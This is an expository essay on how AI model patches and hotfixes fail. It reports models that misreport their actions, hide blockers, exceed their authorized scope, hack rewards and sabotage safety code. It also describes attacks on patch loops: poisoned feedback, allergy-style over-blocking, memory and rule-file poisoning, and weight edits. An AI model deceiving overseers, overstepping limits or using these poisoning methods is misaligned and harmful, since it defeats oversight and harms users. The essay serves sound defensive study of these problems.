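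The only warning came from the expert testers who talk to each new OpenAI model before launch. Some of them said that this model felt slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test scores and satisfied users, released the update, and later called that decision wrong.

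OpenAI spent the next two days watching early use and feedback. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, then began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The prompt patch was a useful stopgap because it took effect long before the old weights were restored everywhere.

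OpenAI then changed how it approves updates:

- Faults such as deception, hallucination and unreliable personality can block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some updates may go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Release notes describe known limitations, including those of small updates.

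A sycophancy test would probably have caught this update, but it won't catch a fault that nobody has thought to measure. Letting testers' impressions block a release catches more kinds of faults, if managers act on vague objections even when the test results look good.

Even a specific test can miss a fault that occurs mainly in one kind of conversation. In 2026, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found it in 9% of them overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage from the company that the software developer Simon Willison quotes. A test set with few conversations about these subjects would make the model look much less sycophantic than it is with people who ask about them.

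People can also manipulate user ratings, and rewards other than approval can go wrong. GPT-5.1, for example, picked up a habit of using its web-browsing tool as a calculator.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI withheld

In September 2026, OpenAI found a similar conflict in GPT-6.1 Astra before release and canceled the model. Astra was a new version of a large model, a much bigger change than a hotfix, but any feedback update can run into the same trade-off.

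Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had come out earlier that month and had tested well on staying within its instructions. One test gave models a difficult or impossible task and checked whether they went beyond the target they were allowed to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

GPT-6.1 was due in October, and OpenAI expected it to be better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). It was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. But it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized scope and one on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

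Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, relays details from the Wall Street Journal, which interviewed Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model sometimes misinformed users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and having it persist when it runs into difficulty. Pearl gives no rates for these faults, so it is hard to judge how much the model had regressed.

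The reward formula suggests how one improvement could cause both regressions, though this is a guess about GPT-6.1's training. Suppose the manufacturer's assistant has to send a supplier three drawings and can find only two. It could stop and report the problem, ask whether to search a colleague's folder, search the folder without asking, or send two drawings and report that it sent three. If the grader gives a high reward for a finished task and a low one for stopping, training makes the last two options more likely. Asking permission gets a low reward because the task is still unfinished, while the false report gets a high one if the grader reads the report and doesn't check the email.

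To avoid this, the engineers have to reward stopping for a good reason differently from giving up. They could give full credit for a justified question and check each report against the log of actions. They would also need test tasks in which the right response is to stop.

The evaluations worked in this case because they measured the two behaviors that had worsened, and OpenAI blocked the release based on the results. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits the company for that but argues that a private developer should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A company under more commercial pressure might have interpreted the same results differently.

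### GPT-6.2 and an instruction to report obstacles

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. Both scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception".

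The company had reduced overstepping, but part of the problem with honest reporting remained. This time it released the models and gave Codex, its coding agent, instructions that substantially reduce the omissions. This rule injection compensates for a fault in the weights, and it works only where the instructions are present. A customer who runs GPT-6.2 in a different harness would have to write similar instructions and test them there.

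There were other side effects. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and that OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse. This further patch could cause over-blocking. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated. This makes the fall in improper actions harder to interpret, because a model that recognizes a simulated workplace may behave better there than in a real one.

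Mowshowitz is less reassured than OpenAI by the similar alignment scores. He considers GPT-6 Astra badly aligned already, and expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so equal scores would mean that alignment had worsened. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he describes a model that solves very hard problems and is good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He gathered user feedback informally, and most of it was negative. This feedback can't show how common the problem is, but it fits a model that was rewarded more for output the grader rated highly than for doing what the user intended.

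### Why narrow training can spread

The side effects so far were fairly close to what the training rewarded, but researchers have also produced much stranger ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without disclosing it. They then asked the model about other subjects, and on eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

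The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. The 20% figure comes from questions they chose because those questions brought out the effect. On a broader set they had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

In one variation of the experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same kind of code but did not become misaligned elsewhere, so the intention that the examples imply seems to matter more than the code itself. In another variation, the training examples contained insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the request. That model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the marker was present and almost never when it was absent, so it would have passed an ordinary test.

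*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger effect from training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, while more than 99% were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights, so it isn't confined to large systems.

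In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause by breaking the models' internal activity into recurring patterns and comparing these before and after the harmful training. One pattern, normally active in text about morally dubious characters, had become stronger. Strengthening it artificially made a healthy model misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. They also found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning that rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers. This kind of training is closer to an RLHF hotfix than training a model to copy examples.

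This explains what changes but not why training doesn't simply teach the model to give bad advice on one subject, such as medicine. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that general misalignment is easier for the model to learn. They trained a model that gave bad advice only on the chosen subject, but they had to add a KL penalty on its answers about other subjects. Without that penalty, training settled on general misalignment, which fit the examples better for a given amount of change to the weights and held up better when the researchers disturbed the weights.

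A team correcting an assistant would not deliberately train it on harmful answers, so these rates don't predict what an ordinary hotfix will do. But bad examples can get in by accident, through wrong labels or a grader that the model can fool. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied the second case at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a test program early so that it reports success. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used for real models and knew to be vulnerable to cheating.

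The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to do worse on tests unrelated to cheating. When asked to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. The researchers had told the model how to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen without that help. But the training used ordinary programming tasks and did not reward sabotage.

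### Remedies that leave the fault in some contexts

MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried to repair the misaligned model with standard RLHF safety training, using requests that resembled ordinary chat. Afterward it behaved well in chat tests but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. For the manufacturer, the equivalent would be an assistant that correctly explains the rule about restricted files when asked, but still attaches one when it works through an inbox.

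Other remedies look better at first. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues restored good behavior in their tests with further training on a few hundred harmless examples. A team can also mix good examples in with the bad ones. A third remedy, inoculation prompting, changes the training instructions. MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model that cheating was acceptable in the training tasks, so that cheating no longer implied bad intentions. The model still cheated, but its misalignment on other tests fell by 75% to 90%.

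*Conditional Misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) put all three remedies through a harder test. Each remedy reduced or eliminated misaligned answers to the usual questions, but misaligned answers returned when the researchers changed the questions to resemble the training examples.

| Remedy | Effect on ordinary tests | Where the fault remained |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing harmless examples into the training data | Few or no misaligned answers | Requests to format the answer as a Python string, even when only 5% of the data was insecure code |
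| Training on harmless examples afterward | Few or no misaligned answers | Requests that resembled the original harmful examples |
| Inoculation prompting | Few or no misaligned answers | Prompts worded like the training instruction, even with the opposite meaning |

The result for inoculation prompting is a particular problem for engineers who combine patches. An engineer might train a model with the line "cheating is acceptable here" and later add "cheating is not acceptable here" to the system prompt. The new line is so similar to the training line that it could trigger the cheating it forbids. Dubiński and colleagues found that this effect was weaker but still present when the model trained on its own outputs, as it does in reinforcement learning, or when the training examples included reasoning.

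Researchers deliberately misaligned the models in these experiments, so the results don't show how often a fix hides a fault in a commercial product. They do show that a low failure rate on familiar questions can't distinguish a repaired model from one that has learned to behave well only on those questions. More generally, penalizing a fault's visible symptoms can remove them without correcting the fault.

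Preventing the bad reward avoids this uncertainty, and MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend it. They also recommend more varied safety training, which in their experiments improved behavior on agentic tasks where training on chat examples had not. Soligo and colleagues' penalty on other subjects could serve a similar purpose in a hotfix. Engineers would compare the new model with the old one on requests unrelated to the correction and penalize changes there. This works only for the subjects they include, and it would also preserve any faults the old model had.

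The manufacturer's engineers should test their retrained assistant in both chat and agentic tasks. Some test requests should copy the format of the training emails, and others should look nothing like them. A leak that returns only in one format would suggest that the training tied the correction to the wrong cue. A model rewarded for sending careful emails may also learn to describe checks it never made, so the engineers should compare the assistant's reports with its logs and include tasks it can't finish without permission.

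## How attackers can turn the patching process against its owner

Automated patching learns from failures, which outsiders can cause. Someone who can't break into a company's AI system may still be able to email it, rate its answers or report its mistakes, and the patching process may turn those emails, ratings and reports into rules or training data. Network security researchers faced the same problem about twenty years ago, when they built software that wrote filters to block computer worms.

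### Lessons from automatic worm signatures

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network. Some worms spread too fast for people to respond, so researchers built signature generators. These programs collected samples of a worm's traffic, found the strings of bytes they shared, and passed those strings to a filter that blocked any traffic containing them.

As Newsome, Karp and Song showed in *Paragraph* (2006), a worm's author could mislead a generator even if every sample it learned from really was a worm. The author adds meaningless strings to the early copies, the generator includes them in the signature, and later copies without them get through. In one version of the attack, each copy contains each of *α* meaningless strings with probability *p*. After the generator has seen *s* samples, the expected share of copies that its signature misses is

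$$F(s) = 1 - p^{\,\alpha p^{s}}.$$

The exponent *αp*ˢ is the expected number of meaningless strings that all *s* samples happen to share. The signature catches a new copy only if that copy contains all of these strings. With 400 strings and *p* = 0.995, the signature misses 85% of copies after 10 samples, 70% after 100 and 15% after 500.

Newsome and colleagues modeled a worm spreading among a million vulnerable computers. Without the deception, Polygraph, the signature generator they studied, stopped the worm after it had infected about 0.5% of them. With the most effective version of the deception, the worm infected 33%. The model assumed that every new signature reached all computers instantly, so a real defender would probably have done worse.

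A worm's author can also make a generator block legitimate traffic. If the worm includes features found in a small share of normal traffic, a statistical generator may have to either miss the worm or block that traffic too. Newsome and colleagues point out that spammers could do the same by borrowing the wording of job offers, so that a filter trained on their spam blocks real offers.

Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, studied attackers who aim to get legitimate traffic blocked. They tested the attack on Autograph, a signature generator. At every workable setting, at least eight of ten rounds produced a signature that blocked the web request they had chosen. Many of the signatures would have blocked all web requests from Internet Explorer.

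Chung and Mok's *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (2007) presents two attacks that get past an obvious defense, checking each new signature against a sample of normal traffic. Their earlier paper had already described how an attacker can evade this check by targeting content that doesn't exist yet, such as a web page whose address will contain next month's date. No sample of past traffic includes that address, so the signature passes the check.

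A patch can also help an attacker find the flaw it fixes. Many security fixes add a check that rejects dangerous input. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) describes software that compares a program with its patched version, finds the added check and calculates an input that fails it. That input is likely to trigger the fault in any unpatched copy. The method worked on five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes and once in under 30 seconds. Windows Update needed about 24 hours to reach 80% of computers, so an attacker who received a patch first could have attacked many computers that didn't have it yet.

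Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that this method automates only one of the many steps in a working attack, and only in certain cases. Brumley and colleagues counted any input that violated a safety condition as an exploit, even if it only crashed the program. Their timings therefore show how fast a patch can reveal a flaw, not how fast someone could take over a computer.

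### What carries over to language models

A patch loop for a language model can also produce a bad rule from correctly labeled cases. Suppose an attacker sends the manufacturer's assistant a series of malicious emails that all mention a purchase order. The loop labels each one as an attack, then drafts a rule against emails that mention purchase orders, which blocks emails from the company's suppliers.

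An engineer is more likely to catch this than the operator of a worm filter was, because the rule is in English and purchase orders plainly aren't the problem. The model that drafts the rule might notice too, but engineers can't count on it. In Zhao and colleagues' harness experiment, an agent tied a rule to a phrase that happened to appear in every request, even though nobody was trying to fool it.

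Newsome and colleagues' main remedy works less well for AI assistants. They recommended running the vulnerable program to see which parts of a sample cause the infection, and building the signature from those parts alone. An engineer can similarly delete phrases from a malicious email and rerun the assistant, but the result is less conclusive because the assistant's responses vary from run to run and several phrases may each be enough to mislead it.

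Retraining on poisoned feedback can also do more harm than a bad signature, because it can affect any answer. A bad signature affects only traffic that contains its strings, and engineers can delete it.

### False reports and poisoned feedback

Attackers can most easily reach the user reports that a patching loop learns from, because many products let anyone with an account rate answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that a single ordinary user could change a model for everyone using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. A model's answers vary, so it sometimes produces the false or harmful one that the attacker wants. The attacker's votes reward that answer, and training on them makes it more common. The researchers used this to plant invented facts and false financial news, and to make the model write less secure code.

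The reward formula for an RLHF hotfix shows how a rare answer can become common. Suppose a model makes a false claim in 1% of its answers to some question. If training gives the claim a reward 4 points higher than the other answers, with *β* = 1, its new probability is

$$\frac{0.01\,e^{4}}{0.01\,e^{4}+0.99}\approx 36\%.$$

The natural defense is to limit how much any one account can influence training. This works well on popular subjects, where thousands of other people vote. On an obscure subject, the attacker's few votes may be the only ones, so the system also needs a minimum number of independent voters before it learns from their ratings. If the system records which account each rating came from, engineers can later remove an attacker's votes and retrain.

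Attackers with access to the training data have a more direct route. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) inserted poisoned preference pairs to make a model speak well or badly of chosen people or organizations. After three rounds of training, the model gave the desired positive answer to at least 95% of test prompts for every target with one dataset, and for four of six targets with the other. Negative opinions were harder to plant. The effect depended on how strongly the poisoned pairs had influenced the reward model, and this link grew stronger with each round, so repeatedly reusing a corrupted reward model may make the problem worse.

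Independent confirmation helps most when the system's owner chooses who confirms. If attackers control 10% of the accounts and the owner picks three at random to check a report, the attackers have a majority with probability

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9)+(0.1)^3 = 2.8\%.$$

If anyone can volunteer as a reviewer, attackers can supply all three confirmations themselves. Honest reviewers can also be wrong about an obscure fact, so for factual corrections, checking a reliable source is better than counting votes.

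The appendix to *VEPA* tests the effect of deliberately false feedback. The researchers corrupted 10% of the observed labels, choosing only examples of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. VEPA's F1 still rose from 0.68 to 0.83 as it learned, compared with 0.86 when the feedback was correct. LiSA finished 0.05 lower and AGrail 0.08 lower. The best alternative reached 0.81, only slightly behind VEPA. The score covers the whole stream of actions, so it doesn't show how well VEPA still recognized prompt injections, which is what an attacker would care about. *VEPA* leaves stronger defenses against such poisoning to future work.

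VEPA's evidence gate, a form of delayed activation, makes one false report nearly harmless, but it counts cases without checking whether they come from different people. With the setting used in the experiments, someone who controlled the labels on 13 matching cases could activate a rule.

Switching a new rule off would be even easier. A rule with 13 supporting cases is active, but one contradicting label raises the requirement to 32 cases, which deactivates it. Counting at most one case per source would make the first attack harder. A person could guard against the second by confirming contradicting labels before the system drops a protective rule.

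Attackers can also target the record of correct decisions that a loop uses to check for regressions. If an outsider gets a forbidden file transfer recorded as correct, a strict limit on regressions would rule out any fix that blocks such transfers, because the fix would count as breaking the planted case. Newsome and colleagues described a similar attack, in which a patient attacker slips misleading samples into the pool of innocent traffic before launching a worm. Using only old records doesn't prevent this if the attacker starts early enough, so engineers should review the cases that cause a patch to fail as well as those that support it.

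### Patches that block legitimate work

A guardrail that learns from attacks gives people a reason to attack it even when they expect to be blocked, because its response may do the damage. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) demonstrates this against SED, a self-updating defense, with the language-model equivalent of Chung and Mok's attack. The attacker causes the damage without touching SED's stored policies. SED observes a genuinely harmful series of actions and writes a policy that can keep blocking the original attack but also causes a lasting loss of legitimate service.

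The defense against this is to have a person review any rule with a wide scope. For the manufacturer's assistant, the system could require approval for any new rule that would have blocked more than a few of last month's legitimate emails. An attacker could still get past this check by targeting something new. Suppose the company is about to launch a product and someone sends malicious emails that use its name. A rule against the name would have blocked no legitimate emails last month, but it would block orders on launch day. Rules based on names or phrases should have an expiry date, and engineers should watch for a jump in refusals after each rule goes live.

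An attacker can also trigger false positives in a guardrail that never changes. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) inserted short pieces of text into harmless requests to make a safeguard refuse them. The attacker must control something that adds text to a user's requests, such as a prompt template on the user's computer. In a separate test, the researchers poisoned the data used to fine-tune a model. The table shows the share of harmless requests that the safeguards then refused. In the first two columns of results, the inserted text was at the end of the request.

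| Safeguard | Inserted text, attacker has the weights | Inserted text, attacker can only send queries | Poisoned fine-tuning, no inserted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 85.1% | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Not tested | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 15.5% | 2.3% |

The fine-tuning attack used only 10 poisoned examples. With 20 examples and an innocent-looking trigger sentence added to each request, refusals rose to 77.8% for GPT-3.5 and 12.5% for GPT-4o. These models are old by late 2026, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the difficulty of defending against the attack may last longer. Zhang and colleagues tried two defenses that other researchers had designed against jailbreaks. With either one, the safeguard caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked more than 10% of ordinary ones.

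The refusals would also enter the patch loop as false positives, and the loop might loosen a guardrail that had nothing wrong with it. Before changing the guardrail, engineers should look at the full text it received. Zhang and colleagues likewise advise users who see many refusals to inspect the whole path their requests take.

Some attacks slow a guardrail down instead of making it refuse. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes an attack that places text in documents an agent will fetch, causing the guardrail's model to reason at great length. The guardrail produced 13 to 63 times as much text as usual when researchers tested it alone, and delays in complete systems were up to 148 times as long. One document could also delay other agents that shared the guardrail.

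A time limit caps the delay, but engineers then have to decide what happens when time runs out. If the system lets the action go ahead, attackers can get around the guardrail by causing a delay, and if the system blocks it, legitimate work stops. When time runs out, the manufacturer could block emails to outsiders but let the assistant keep reading the calendar.

### Tampering with stored rules, memories and weights

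An attacker who can edit the stored rules doesn't need to get a bad rule through the patching loop. *Membrane* (2026) compares poisoning the feedback with writing directly to the memory where a guardrail stores its lessons. When 20% of the feedback was poisoned, wrongful refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4% and successful attacks only from 2.1% to 2.5%. The guardrail rarely retrieved the poisoned entries, and a separate check removed 33% to 40% of those it did retrieve. An attacker who could write directly to the memory raised wrongful refusals to 32.1%, concentrated on topics the attacker chose. Restricting write access was therefore at least as important as filtering the feedback.

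An outsider may not need write access to an agent's memory if the agent saves what it reads. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) examines how corrupted material from an agent's tools can end up in its long-term memory during ordinary work. It describes an earlier attack in which malicious web pages led an agent to store instructions that changed its behavior when it later retrieved them. The defense that fits this attack is provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from. The manufacturer's assistant could remember the contents of a supplier's email, but only staff should be able to turn them into a standing instruction.

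Rule files for coding agents need the same protection. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents readily follow these files, so anyone who gets a bad line accepted into a project's AGENTS.md can influence every later session. Many public projects accept changes from strangers, and a line such as "skip the security tests to save time" might look like a routine change. Projects should require a designated owner to approve changes to these files, and should prevent agents from editing their own rule files. Reviewers also need software that displays invisible characters, because the model may read text that reviewers can't see.

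A review policy is of little use if people can bypass it, as someone did when they changed Grok's prompt in May 2025. The system that loads prompts and rule files should accept only versions with a recorded approval. It can check the approval with a digital signature, a code that only an approved reviewer's key can produce and that no longer matches if the text changes.

A harmful model edit is harder to spot than a bad line in a file. The attacker needs to either change the weights a company uses or persuade the company to download a modified copy of an open model. General tests may miss the edit. Pope and colleagues found that even ten ordinary edits with strange side effects barely showed up on a yes-or-no benchmark.

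Provenance again gives better protection. Engineers can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight does, and compare it with the one the developer published. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the file since the developer published the hash, but not that the developer's copy was sound. If the hashes differ and the engineers have the original, they can subtract its weights from those of the suspect file. A single ROME edit would stand out because the difference is a rank-one matrix in one layer, though further training would obscure it.

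### What a published patch gives away

An attacker who reads a rule can often work out what it misses. Anyone who reads that the manufacturer's guardrail blocks restricted attachments can guess that it may not block the same figures in the body of an email. Keeping rules secret makes these gaps harder to discover, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes, which is why xAI began publishing Grok's prompts. One compromise is to fix the gap before publishing the rule.

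With open models, anyone can download the old and new versions and compare their answers to the same requests. From the differences, an attacker can infer what the developer corrected and exploit the flaw against people who still run the old version. Brumley and colleagues' timings don't indicate how long this comparison would take, because their method looks for a check in a program's code, and retrained weights don't contain one.

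A provider that runs the model itself is better placed, since attackers can't inspect the weights and the provider can update everyone at once. But providers often release changes gradually to limit the damage from a bad patch. If attackers could exploit the fault being fixed, a gradual release recreates the gap that Brumley and colleagues warned about, when people who have the patch can study it while others still lack it. The provider has to weigh that risk against the chance that the patch is faulty.

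### Slower protection against real attacks

Most of these defenses delay the patch. If a new attack occurs five times a day and reviewers label half the cases, VEPA's evidence gate would take about five days to activate a refusal rule, or 23 days at the stricter 95% standard. Other safeguards might stop some of the attacks in the meantime, but if a company relied on the gate alone, more people would be harmed before it acted.

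A narrow, temporary block can reduce the delay without giving an attacker much to exploit. If the manufacturer's assistant sends a restricted file to an unknown address, the system could immediately block that address for two days while a person investigates. A false report would interrupt mail to only one recipient, though an attacker with many addresses could still get more files until the engineers approve a broader rule. Rules that allow something new should wait for approval, because delaying a legitimate email usually does less harm than leaking a file.

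Engineers also need to limit how many temporary blocks one source can cause. Otherwise an attacker could report every supplier in turn, and the narrow blocks together would stop as much business as one broad rule.

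## Replaying past cases against a proposed patch

If a patch loop releases its own patches, replaying past cases with and without a new patch may be the last check before the patch reaches users. Engineers need both target cases, which are the failures that prompted the patch, and background cases, which the system already handled correctly. For the manufacturer's assistant, the email with the cost spreadsheet is a target case, and last month's emails with approved drawings are background cases.

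### Comparing two versions case by case

Engineers should rerun past cases on both the patched and unpatched systems instead of comparing the patched system with the old record. A model that fails a request 60% of the time will pass about 40% of reruns without a patch, and a comparison with the recorded failure would wrongly credit the patch for those passes. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) therefore reruns an agent's current rules on every test set and accepts a new rule only if it produces a net gain over that fresh run and no more regressions.

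Many teams also give both versions the same random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, so that less of the difference between them is due to chance. But *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that two answers from the same weights and seed can begin alike and still diverge, so a single pair of answers doesn't show what a change caused.

A sign test allows for this by counting the cases where only one version succeeds. Call these wins (*w*) if the patched version succeeds and losses (*ℓ*) if the unpatched one does. If the patch made no difference, each such case would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of at least *w* wins among *m* = *w* + *ℓ* cases would then be

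$$p=\frac{1}{2^{m}}\sum_{k=w}^{m}\binom{m}{k}.$$

Five wins and three losses give *p* = 0.36, which is weak evidence, while eight wins and no losses give *p* = 0.004.

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of test with the usual practice of accepting any edit that raises an agent's average score, using four models and five sets of tasks. Under the usual practice, accepted edits broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the cases the agent could already solve. With the stricter test, the range was 0% to 5.1%, and final scores were 8.7 points higher on average. Most of that gain (6.2 points) came from comparing the versions case by case, and the rest from requiring statistical significance.

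### Huawei's automatic checks

Huawei's commercial search assistant depends heavily on replay because no person approves its patches individually. The assistant matches requests, such as one for a birthday cake with a printed photo, to items in a constantly changing catalog. Its patches add, revise, merge or delete short written guidelines. For example, a guideline might be to consider photo-printing services as well as physical goods when a request mentions a custom photo. Each guideline applies to one category of request and to either the search for items or the final selection.

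In the system Zhou and colleagues describe, ordinary code first rejects any patch that is badly formatted, refers to a guideline that doesn't exist, or contradicts itself, for example by revising and deleting the same guideline. The system then replays each remaining patch separately, running the guidelines with and without it under up to three matched seeds.

For the target and background queries, a judge model compares the two sets of search results and either picks the better one or answers "uncertain". The system also runs 545 labeled queries and calculates precision (the share of displayed items that are right), recall (the share of right items that it displays) and F1, which combines the two. A patch has to meet all of these limits:

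| Check | Limit over all three seeds | Limit for any one seed |
|---|---|---|
| Each target query | More wins than losses, at most one "uncertain" | None |
| Background queries lost | 2% | 4% |
| Background queries uncertain | 5% | 10% |
| Drop in precision | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Drop in recall | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Drop in F1 | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |

Every target query must pass separately, so an excellent repair of one can't make up for a failure on another. Each seed also has its own limits, so one bad run can fail a patch even if the other two are good. To save time, the system stops testing a patch once it can no longer pass, but it accepts a patch only after all three runs are complete.

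### Patches that pass alone but fail together

Suppose the manufacturer's engineers have two patches for the assistant. One tells it to send suppliers a link to a shared folder instead of attaching files, and the other tells it never to send outsiders a link to a company folder. The assistant can still get a drawing to a supplier with either patch alone, but not with both.

Small losses can also add up. Two patches that each lower F1 by 0.2 points would individually stay within Huawei's limit of 0.3, but if their effects added, the combined loss of 0.4 would exceed it.

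Huawei's system therefore replays patches in combination. It ranks those that passed alone, mainly by how well they repaired their target queries, and adds them one at a time. After each addition, it repeats the checks on the whole combination and drops the new patch if any check fails. Nine patches need at most nine combined replays this way, whereas testing every possible combination would take 511. But the result depends on the order, since an early patch can cause a later one to be dropped that would have been more useful.

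In contrast, *Self-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that merges all compatible edits that passed separate tests in the same round. The merged version needs its own test before anyone uses it, because the separate tests can't reveal a conflict like the one over folder links.

### A month of automatic updates

Between May 15 and June 14, 2026, Huawei's system ran nine overnight batches of updates, two a week. It replayed 83 candidate patches and applied 45 of them. The published figures don't show how many of the other 38 passed on their own and failed only when combined with others. A typical batch took 2.2 hours and used about 10,800 language model calls, and staff spent an average of 0.7 hours a week on maintenance.

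The number of guidelines grew from 43 to 62. One patch can contain several operations, so the totals below are higher than the number of patches.

| Operation | Proposed | Applied |
|---|---|---|
| Add a guideline | 49 | 25 |
| Revise one | 27 | 19 |
| Merge several | 12 | 5 |
| Delete one | 3 | 1 |

At that rate, the store would reach its limit of 100 guidelines in about two more months. A system that adds rules this much faster than it removes them needs a way to retire old ones, and replay can help with that too.

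An audit later found that three guidelines had been too broad and one had become outdated. The auditors looked only at the 19 revisions and one deletion that the system had applied, so it had already corrected these four faults. Nobody searched the remaining guidelines for similar faults, so there may be more than four.

Replay is poorly suited to finding stale guidelines because it uses a frozen copy of the catalog. Zhou and colleagues tested a fixed set of guidelines on a catalog from four weeks later. When no item matched a query, the assistant wrongly offered one 23.1% of the time if the relevant part of the catalog had changed and 13.3% of the time if it hadn't. The queries in the first group may have been harder anyway, but the gap is a reason to rerun the replay when the data changes, even if the guidelines haven't.

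The 14-day trial of Huawei's system tested the guidelines and the live catalog checks together, so it doesn't show how much replay contributed. Bad results fell most for requests that nothing in the catalog could satisfy, and the catalog checks alone might account for much of that improvement.

Moll and colleagues' experiments isolate the effect of replay better. On a benchmark of work with electronic health records, their method raised the success rate of the model gpt-oss-120b from 40.6% to 88.8%. When they let the agent adopt new rules without the acceptance test, it did no better than with no rules. On a second version of the benchmark the gains were smaller, and GPT-4.1 didn't improve. They also added the acceptance test to five rival methods. All five improved on familiar kinds of task but none did on unfamiliar ones, so replay explains only part of the method's success. Replay also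 took up most of the method's computation, with about 411 calls to a language model per batch of updates.

### What could still pass Huawei's checks

The most serious gap is gradual decline. Huawei's system compares each batch with the guidelines in force when that batch began, so every batch may lower F1 by another 0.3 points. Nine batches could lower it by

$$9 \times 0.3 = 2.7 \text{ points}$$

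without failing a check. That is what the rule permits, not what happened, and many of the patches may have raised F1. But two batches a week for a year would permit a drop of 31 points. Engineers can close this gap by also comparing each batch with a fixed older version and limiting the total decline.

Even a perfect result on the 545 labeled queries would leave some room for regressions. If a patch breaks a share *q* of cases, the probability that it breaks none of 545 independent ones is (1 − *q*)^545. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

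$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/545} \approx 0.55\%.$$

In a million requests, that would be about 5,500 regressions. With fewer cases, the upper limit is much higher. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies the same reasoning, at a slightly stricter confidence level, to eight runs without a success and gets an upper limit of about 37%. Running the 545 queries under three seeds doesn't make them 1,635 independent cases, because a type of request missing from the set is missing all three times. The limit also assumes that the queries resemble future ones.

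The check on target queries is weak for a different reason. If a patch changes the results for a target query without improving them, and the judge always picks a winner, the patch has an even chance of getting more wins than losses in three trials. It must also pass the background checks, but that is easy for a patch that affects few background queries. Using more target queries, or running more trials of each, would reject more of these useless patches.

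DeepSeek-V3 both writes and judges Huawei's patches, so the same mistaken standard for a good result could lead it to write a bad patch and then approve it. The labeled queries reduce this risk because their score doesn't depend on the judge's preferences. Judges can also favor whichever result appears first. Huawei's instructions tell its judge to avoid this, but *Designer-RSI* (2026), a system that updates a graphic-design agent, guards against it more directly by showing its judge each pair of designs in both orders.

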